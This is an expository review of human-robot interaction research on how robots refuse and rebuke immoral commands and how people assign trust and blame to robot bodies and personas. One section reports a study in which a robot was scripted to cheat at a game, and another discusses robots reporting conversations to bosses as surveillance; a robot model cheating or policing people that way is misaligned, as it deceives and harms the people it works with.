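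People do not always prefer directness from machines. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine making choices such as ordering a burger and fries, then had a chatbot try to change their minds. Telling them directly what they should not eat provoked more resentment and was less persuasive than a polite suggestion, although some people found the polite version dull. The chatbot was interfering with the user's own choice, whereas Riley's requests would mostly have harmed Sam or broken the rules of the task, so the robot has more justification for speaking plainly.

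### What is a rebuke for?

Mott and Williams (2023) investigated why people want a robot to answer in a particular way, which ratings do not explain. In their online survey, written as a story, 40 participants imagined their first day as a "Robot Behavior Designer" on a team of humans and robots. They then chose whether the robots should answer sexist remarks from human teammates by apologising, arguing or attacking. *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (Mott, 2024) describes their answers in detail.

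Participants largely agreed that a good response should teach the violator something. One thought that a scolding would only cut the discussion short "instead of getting at the why". Participants also objected to robots that apologised, because an apology moved the blame from the person who made the remark to its target. Several worried about bystanders, such as women in the room who could take the apology as a sign that the remark was acceptable, even if the robot had no feelings to hurt.

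A few people would allow a robot to be harsher than the offence deserved, some if the violator had no intention of learning and others if harshness would protect somebody's dignity.

They disagreed about whether a robot should rebuke anyone. Some thought every member of a team shares this responsibility, while others thought only leaders have it. One man who thought all humans should speak up didn't want robots to, saying that people who buy one would not want it "to challenge your thoughts and beliefs". Mott suggests that designers consider the setting. In a classroom, it may be best to leave rebukes to teachers, while in an airport full of strangers a robot may need to respond itself.

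In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that a robot should estimate how much blame the requester deserves, then decide separately how much to express based on its own social standing. A robot with little standing might fail to influence the group by expressing blame, and lose what standing it had. It can express much less blame by talking about itself, saying "I would be a bad robot if I did that" instead of "You're a bad person for asking me".

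### When the robot seems male or female

The same refusal may also go down differently depending on whether people see the robot as male or female. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, varied the gender of the robot and of the human in an experiment on refused commands. Their results suggest three tendencies:

- People may look more favourably on a male robot that rejects a command than on a female one.
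- They may also look more favourably on a robot that rejects a man's command than on one that rejects a woman's.
- Robots may make a better impression when their gender matches that of the people they are talking to and of those watching.

These tendencies can conflict. All three favour a male robot that refuses a man in front of other men. When a female robot refuses a woman, the third favours it but the first two count against it. Jackson and colleagues call the interplay complicated and word their conclusions cautiously.

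One participant in Mott's survey expected something like the first tendency. She thought others would hear Pepper as more aggressive than Nao because they would see Pepper as a woman, whereas Nao had "the social capital to be more aggressive".

A designer could use such findings to make a robot more popular, for example by giving a male voice to any robot that has to refuse commands. But in his book *Degrees of Freedom* (2025), Williams worries that robots built to meet people's expectations can reinforce stereotypes. If people penalise female robots for saying no, avoiding the penalty by using a male voice also reinforces the idea that refusing is a man's job. The same worry applies to proportionality, since experimenters find the "right" level of harshness by asking people what seems right to them. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that sexism and gendered expectations of politeness call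 into question the idea of an "optimally proportional" response.

### The Confucian case for blame

Most of this research treats embarrassment as a cost that a robot should keep low. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue that a robot should sometimes be willing to blame people openly, even if this is impolite. Their argument has four steps:

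1. People see robots as moral agents and take cues from them about which norms apply.
2. A robot that belongs to a group must therefore show that it accepts the group's norms, and must object when somebody proposes to break one.
3. A rebuke that assigns blame does this openly, so the ability to give one is a test of a robot's moral competence.
4. In Confucian ethics, such a rebuke can also benefit the wrongdoer, because it helps to cultivate the "heart of shame", a part of moral self-improvement.

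The last step would change Wen and Williams's formula by counting some face threat as a benefit. But they warn that nobody knows how large this benefit is. A robot that gave it too much weight might look for chances to shame people in public.

Scholars disagree about whether shame improves people. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, notes that English-language philosophers and psychologists mostly presume that shame is destructive, while Confucian philosophers and many East Asian communities associate it with moral growth. She suggests that robots could help researchers study the question, because an experimenter can control a robot's behaviour in ways that are impossible with a human critic. Mott's participants agreed with the Confucian view that a rebuke should improve the wrongdoer, but many thought that harshness would prevent this.

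There is some evidence that a robot's objections can change what people do. In experiments by Briggs and Scheutz, a robot protested when people told it to knock down a tower of cans it had just built. Briggs and colleagues report that between a third and a half of participants stopped before the robot had run out of protests. The robot pleaded and showed distress but did not blame anyone, so the experiments don't show whether blame would work better or teach a lasting lesson.

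The Confucian approach also affects the reason a robot gives. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) contrast Western theories based on rules with a Confucian ethics based on roles. A robot using a rule-based approach might say that stealing is wrong, while one using a role-based approach might say that a good teammate would not ask for this. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Gunkel (2020) welcomes the Confucian approach because most robot ethics is preoccupied with whether an individual machine qualifies as a moral agent.

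Mott's formal reply resembles a role-based refusal because it mentions the robot's duty and what "we" do "on this team". Its high ratings are encouraging for role-based refusals, but they may also reflect the reply's apology and lack of explicit condemnation. A fair comparison would keep the tone constant and change only whether the robot appeals to a rule or a role.

### Who else is listening?

The online replication ended with an open-ended question about what else participants would want to know before judging the robot in a real workplace. Only five of the 200 commented on the robot's choice of words, while many more asked about the system behind it.

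About 20 people were concerned about data. One asked whether the robot would report bad behaviour to anyone else, or tell the absent teammate afterwards. Another 17 raised its ability to enforce norms, and several wondered whether it could punish them as well as scold them. Sixteen asked about its place in the organisation, for example whether it had authority over the team "like a manager or supervisor". About 15 raised the values and possible biases of its creators.

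The scenario may have encouraged some of these worries, because the robot kept the team's score and handed out the codes for their pay. But the question did not mention privacy or power. The answers also show that proportionality is incomplete, because it concerns only the wording of a reply, and the severity of a reply also depends on what the robot does with the conversation afterwards. "Your request is unacceptable" is a mild criticism unless the robot reports the conversation to the boss, which makes it a threat.

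A robot also has to monitor people to notice when they break a norm. Wen and Williams worry about "norm policing", in which such robots become surveillance machines or tools of state oppression. Mott and colleagues conclude that these dangers may sometimes outweigh the benefits of responding at all, and that designers should address them before they refine how the robot responds. They are especially concerned about companion robots for adolescents, who might discuss their mental health or sexuality with one without understanding who else could learn what they said.

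## Whom do people trust and blame when a robot does wrong?

Williams often predicts in his papers that a robot will lose people's trust if it breaks a norm or seems willing to break one. Jackson and Williams added in 2020 that a robot that gives a false impression of its morals loses trust needlessly, and that its team suffers too. But the early experiments provide no evidence about trust. In the 2018 study of the robot told to destroy a computer, the researchers collected ratings of trust and likeability but left them out of the paper. The researchers in the 2019 video study left the question of trust for later work.

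The lab did measure trust from 2021 onwards, but in other situations. The mine experiment by Starr and colleagues used all 16 items of the MDMT to compare advisers in a moral dilemma. An experiment with simulated space robots and its replication used versions of the capacity-trust items but not the moral ones. No robot in these experiments asked about, refused or rebuked an immoral command, so the results bear only indirectly on the original prediction.

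### Advice in a moral dilemma

In the mine experiment, an assistant advises a repairman whether to divert a runaway train, which would kill one miner but save four. People tend to blame a robot more than a human for not diverting the train, but they often blame a human less for not diverting it than for diverting it. A robot adviser could therefore recommend the choice people expect of robots, or the one that would bring its listener less blame. Starr and colleagues tested which recommendation would make the better impression.

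Participants preferred advisers who recommended diverting the train, whether the adviser was a human or a robot. The researchers had expected the opposite for human advisers.

| Adviser and advice | Blame (0–10) | Capacity trust (0–7) | Likeability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, divert | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Robot, divert | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Human, leave | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Robot, leave | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

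Participants blamed robots more than humans overall (Bayes factor 122). The difference was clear when the adviser recommended leaving the train on its course (Bayes factor 70), but not when the adviser recommended diverting it (0.70). Starr and colleagues suggest that people expect robots to follow moral norms more reliably than humans, whose lapses they can understand.

The finding about blame applies only to people willing to blame a robot. The researchers excluded everyone who rejected the idea, along with another 18 percent of the sample who thought giving advice deserves no blame or who divided the blame between adviser and repairman. This left a little over half of the 555 people recruited. If the people who refused to blame a robot had been counted as giving it zero blame, and were evenly spread between the two kinds of advice, both of the robot's average blame ratings would have been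 lower than the human's.

More surprisingly, moral advice affected capacity trust as well as moral trust. Capacity trust averaged 4.9 for advisers who recommended diverting the train and 4.0 for those who recommended leaving it. Moral trust averaged 4.4 and 3.8 for the same two groups. Participants apparently took good moral advice as a sign of competence. A robot that recommended diverting the train earned more capacity trust than a human who gave the same advice.

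This supports Williams's prediction in a general way, because a robot lost trust when it gave advice people disagreed with, but so did a human. The story was also a dilemma in which somebody dies either way, which is very different from an order to steal a cash box. Participants also judged the advice before anyone had acted on it.

### A robot that cheats

An experiment outside Williams's lab comes closer to the prediction. In *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour*, Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2025) had 62 people compete in person against a mobile robot with an arm in a turn-based scavenger hunt. The robot broke social norms with some participants and behaved properly with a control group. An earlier conference paper on the game, *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception*, gives cheating and loud noises as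 examples of the violations.

People trusted the norm-breaking robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more uncomfortable. They also rated the robot as less competent, which fits the pattern in the mine experiment. They showed more physical signs of stress, spoke more and reacted more emotionally. Their ratings are better evidence about trust than those of people who read a story, because they faced an opponent in person and could lose the game.

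It is harder to tell which violation made people trust the robot less. Cheating breaks a moral rule, but a loud noise may be only an irritation or a sign of a fault. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, treat errors and deliberate choices as separate causes of lost trust. A clean comparison would keep people's losses the same in both conditions and change only whether the robot had failed or had chosen to harm them.

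### One voice, two machines

A robot's body is the physical machine, and its identity is the named persona that speaks through it. Because the two can be separated, Williams thinks it is too simple to treat a robot as a single thing that people either trust or don't, as all these experiments do.

Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Identity Performance in Multi-Robot Distributed Systems*, developed this idea using NASA's Astrobees, cube-shaped robots that fly inside the International Space Station. Each has its own body and name, but the computing that controls it is spread over several machines. On the Gateway, a station NASA was then planning to put in orbit around the Moon, the robots and the station itself could form one system with many bodies. The system would perform separate personalities for the crew's benefit and could stop at any time.

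Suppose an astronaut is working beside Astrobee 1 when Astrobee 2, in another part of the station, detects a leak. The system could use Astrobee 1's body to report it in three ways:

- **No identity:** "There's a leak in the logistics module."
- **A messenger:** "Astrobee 2 says there's a leak in the logistics module."
- **A visiting identity:** "This is Astrobee 2. There's a leak in the logistics module."

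In the last case, the persona of Astrobee 2 speaks one sentence through Astrobee 1's body. If the alarm turns out to be false, the astronaut might distrust the machine that spoke, the machine whose sensor failed, the persona called Astrobee 2, or the whole system.

Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) named their account Deconstructed Trustee Theory. It makes three predictions:

1. People can trust a robot's body and its identity to different degrees.
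2. The way robots talk can widen the difference, for example when one persona speaks through another's machine.
3. Seeing a blameworthy act can widen it further.

Williams and colleagues based the last prediction on the idea that people who see something go wrong look for someone to blame, and a name gives them a candidate. They also cite evidence that people blame more intensely, and with finer distinctions, than they praise. They therefore expected people to be more selective in withdrawing trust than in placing it.

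### Who caused the air leak?

To test the theory, Williams and his colleagues showed 210 people online a short video of two simulated Astrobees, a purple one called Bumble and a yellow one called Honey. The purple robot flies off to work while the yellow one stays with the viewer. At the end, a voice from the yellow body reports an air leak.

The researchers varied whether Bumble had discovered the leak or caused it, and whether the news came in Honey's voice or in Bumble's, speaking through the yellow body. Participants then rated the reliability and capability of each body and each identity separately.

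The names Honey and Bumble, which NASA uses for two of the real robots, were a weakness in the design. People may associate "Honey" with a warm woman and "Bumble" with a clumsy man, and the voices also differed in gender. If viewers trusted Honey's identity more than the yellow body, they may just have liked the name.

In *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, Bejarano and Williams repeated the experiment with 189 people and new names for the robots. The purple and yellow robots were now either Andrew and Tyler, with masculine voices, or Sarah and Lauren, with feminine ones. Ratings for the two pairs were statistically equivalent, so the researchers combined them.

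| Question | First experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Did the culprit's identity lose more trust than its body? | Yes, for capability | Yes, for capability and reliability (Bayes factors of about 100) |
| Did people trust the messenger's body less than its identity? | Yes, for reliability | Not overall, but its body lost trust when the other robot had caused the leak (40) |
| Did it matter whose voice came from the messenger's body? | People saw the body as less reasonable to trust, for capability | That effect did not recur, but people trusted the messenger's body and identity less (11) |

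The first result is the most secure. People who learned that a robot had caused a leak held it against the persona more than the machine, even when the two robots had the same gender and neither had a comical name. The other two original findings did not recur in the same form, and may have been due to the old names or to chance. The replication only paired robots of the same gender, so it can't rule out that gender matters when one robot seems male and the other female.

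The loss of trust in the messenger was new. The yellow robot had only passed on the news, yet people lost trust in its body whichever voice delivered the news. Bejarano and Williams describe this as a tendency to "shoot the messenger". It is a problem for any robot that has to report another's mistakes.

These experiments provide little evidence about moral trust, because participants rated only reliability and capability. Causing an air leak may also be an accident rather than a moral wrong. According to the theory, blameworthy acts separate body from identity, but a serious malfunction might do the same.

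How people distribute trust also depends on how many robots they think they are dealing with. Bejarano and Williams's *Understanding and Influencing User Mental Models of Robot Identity* describes the same replication and a further study in which 166 people watched animated storyboards of robot groups. People more often pictured a single mind or identity spread over several bodies when the robots shared behaviour and qualities, and separate individuals when the robots differed. Someone who imagines a single mind might naturally hold one robot's misdeed against them all, though the storyboard study did not test this. *No Name, No Voice, Less Trust* (Bejarano and Williams, 2023) reports a later study, with 94 people, of how the way a robot group presents itself affects the spread of trust among its members.

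### Two personas in one robot

Researchers can separate a robot's identity from its body by moving a persona between machines or by putting two personas in one machine. Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the second in *Meet My Sidekick!*, a laboratory study at Northeastern University. Their robot had a camera for a head and an arm with a gripper. In one version, a persona called Ping controlled the head and base while another, Pong, controlled the arm, and each spoke from its own loudspeaker. In a second version, Ping and Pong shared the whole robot, and in a third, Ping was the only persona.

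The robot made planned mistakes. In a sorting task, it twice failed to grasp a block and later dropped another off the table. In a joint task, it swept away the pattern of blocks it was building with the participant, who then had to help put them back.

After the sorting task, 8 of the 12 people who met the divided robot blamed only Pong, while 8 of the 12 who met the shared robot blamed both personas. After the joint task, the pattern was similar but the difference was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues think this is because sweeping the blocks away involved turning the base, which Ping controlled, as well as moving the gripper.

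This agrees with Williams's idea that people direct blame at a particular persona. The results for trust do not clearly support him. The researchers predicted that Pong would lose trust and Ping would keep it, but their main analysis found no evidence that dividing the robot made a difference. They then noticed that four participants seemed to have confused the two names. When they swapped those people's answers, Pong's reliability rating fell from 4.5 to 3.1, while Ping's showed no clear change. This fits the theory, but the researchers made the correction after seeing the data, and the study had only 12 people per version.

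Moore and colleagues suggest that designers could give the tasks most likely to fail to a minor persona, so that people keep trusting the rest of the robot. In their own study, however, the same mistakes produced no clear fall in trust when Ping was alone, so there may have been little loss of trust for a second persona to prevent.

### When people trust a robot too much

People are sometimes right to lose trust in a robot, for example if it really would smash the computer. But Williams worried that asking for clarification could make a robot lose trust it deserved, because it would sound willing to do something it would have refused to do.

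In *Voice in the Machine*, Williams et al. warn of the opposite error, trusting robots too much. A physical body makes people more trusting and compliant, and speech makes a machine seem more human and intelligent, so a robot with both may persuade people on subjects it knows nothing about. Williams et al. expect people to overtrust such robots far more than smart speakers, and to trust them on ethical matters too. That would let a robot change people's morals for better or worse, whether or not anyone intended it to.

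Participants in the mine experiment gave the robot less moral trust than a human, which suggests some caution about that last claim. This does not refute the warning, because people can trust a robot less than a person and still trust it more than it deserves. The experiment also used a written story, which cannot reproduce the effect of a machine talking in the same room.

Williams et al. recommend that robots make clear how expert they are and how certain they are of what they say. Designers should limit a robot to topics on which they can guarantee responsible speech, and not every robot needs to make small talk. A robot may need to tell people that it wasn't built to discuss a topic. In 2023, they also advised researchers not to use large language models to generate robots' speech, because the models' output is often fluent but not accurate or appropriate.

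### Does blaming the robot protect its makers?

A common objection to treating robots as moral agents is that it helps their makers avoid blame. People who blame the robot for an injury may pay less attention to the company that sold it.

Stedtler and Leventi's *Who is responsible?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human when it was described as autonomous, but about as much as the surrounding circumstances when it was described as non-autonomous. It also cites research in which people preferred robots that took the blame for mistakes to robots that blamed a person or the team. A manufacturer could exploit both tendencies by advertising a robot's independence and programming it to apologise. If people blame the persona for a failure more than the machine, the manufacturer could also rename the robot without fixing the fault. The suggestion to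 use a minor persona for risky tasks could be abused in the same way.

But it is unclear whether blaming a robot reduces the blame people assign to its maker. They could blame both fully, as they might blame a reckless driver and the garage that neglected the brakes. Starr and colleagues did not ask participants how much blame the robot's maker deserved, and Moore's participants could choose only Ping, Pong, both or neither. Many people in the mine experiment also refused to blame a robot at all. Stedtler and Leventi cite the philosopher Fabio Tollon's argument that AI systems do not erode our ability to hold someone responsible. They themselves worry that the burden may fall on disadvantaged groups, whom people expect to make up for a robot's errors and may blame if they don't.

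Williams does not appear to have answered the objection directly. His closest reply is in *Voice in the Machine*, which holds the people who build talking robots responsible for the robots' risks, including the choice of where to use them. Williams and colleagues also argue that a robot may be an agent from a user's perspective but not from that of a developer who can see its algorithms. Someone can therefore study the blame people direct at robots without concluding that the robots are at fault.

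This reply addresses who ought to be responsible, but the objection is about whom the public will blame. Users see the robot's persona, not its algorithms, and designers decide how much of the underlying system to reveal. Jackson, Bejarano and colleagues (2021) examine arguments for and against giving robots identities that hide the shared system controlling them. The objection is a reason not to hide it, since people cannot easily blame a company for a system they do not know exists.
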